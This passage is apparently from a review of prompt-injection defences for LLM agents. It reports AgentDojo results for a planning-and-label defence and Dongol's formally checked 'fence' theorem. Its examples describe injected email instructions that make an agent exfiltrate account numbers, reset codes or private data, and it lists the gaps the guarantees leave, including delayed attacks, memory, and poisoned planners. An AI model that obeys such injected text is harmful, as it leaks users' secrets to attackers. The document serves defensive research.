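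Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into two to five successive requests.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One request, no label check | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request, label check | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, no label check | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, label check | 35.3% | 0.2% |
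| Several requests, no label check, saved values shown to the planner | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The label check reduced the number of completed tasks by a little under half and could stop few further attacks, because planning in advance had already defeated nearly all of them. About 53% of the single-request trials ended when the check rejected the plan, usually because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to a more protected tool. The 0.2% may overstate how many attacks succeeded, because it includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

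Hiding saved values only slightly reduced how often later plans retrieved them. When an earlier request had stored the needed result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the label check and 89.9% with it. The rates were 80.1% and 73.4% if cases where nothing had been stored are counted as failures.

The experiment reveals little about delayed attacks. In the last row of the table, showing the planner the saved values should have exposed it to hostile text from earlier requests, yet attack success rose only to 0.6%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the standard AgentDojo attack they used is a weak test of this danger. It targets the task in progress and is not specially designed to persist until a later one.

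### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

A simpler rule is to take away an agent's dangerous tools as soon as it reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, by Brijesh Dongol, proves when this is enough. The proofs are part of a framework called PlanTERS, and the proof assistant Isabelle has checked them all.

Dongol needed a definition of security that doesn't condemn useful agents. A calendar assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting discloses private information by design. PlanTERS therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs with different secrets, in which the attacker supplies the same content but observes different results. The agent is relatively secure if

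for every leak (r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>) of the agent, the reference agent has a leak (v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>) with the same two secrets.

The matching runs must also begin with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker's content may differ. If an injected command makes the assistant send the calendar, the result is still relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. If the command also makes it send a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

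The main theorem states that every plan with a fence is relatively secure, however the model interprets hostile text. A fence is a rule that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

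Suppose an agent looks up Alice's account number, then reads an email and summarises it for her. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. The fence has already withdrawn the web tool, so the call fails, but Alice still gets her summary because the task doesn't require web access.

If the agent reads the email and then a secret before giving up its tools, an injection in the email can send the secret out. If it gives up the tools after the email but before the secret, the injection can still expose anything private already in the agent's memory. An agent that handles one request after another must eventually get its tools back, which is safe only in a fresh session where the model retains nothing from the earlier content. Long-term memory can carry that content into the new session.

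A fence would stop the email to Dana, because the agent would lose the mail tool when it opened the minutes. This loss doesn't count under the definition, since the reference agent loses the tool too. A harness that refused every call would be perfectly secure by the same standard. Dongol notes that the fence is the trusted-action policy of FIDES with one label for the whole context, so it has the same loss of usefulness as the ordinary agent with labels.

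If the agent has to send something after reading untrusted text, the user can approve the message, but the approval must cover its exact contents. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, which allows one use of the mail tool. The injection makes the agent send private data first, and the harness then refuses Alice's reply. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether a private value matches the approved text.

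The proofs exclude several common situations, including multi-agent systems, hostile tool descriptions, and tools whose replies depend on the query, such as search engines. Because the proofs concern leaks, they don't rule out an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. They also exclude agents whose model chooses every tool call, as in ReAct, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with.

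The guarantee does not cover an untrusted planner, for a similar reason. If hostile text has already added a step to the plan that emails the minutes to a stranger, the reference agent follows the same plan and sends the same email. The comparison would then show no leak beyond those in the plan, and the agent would count as secure.
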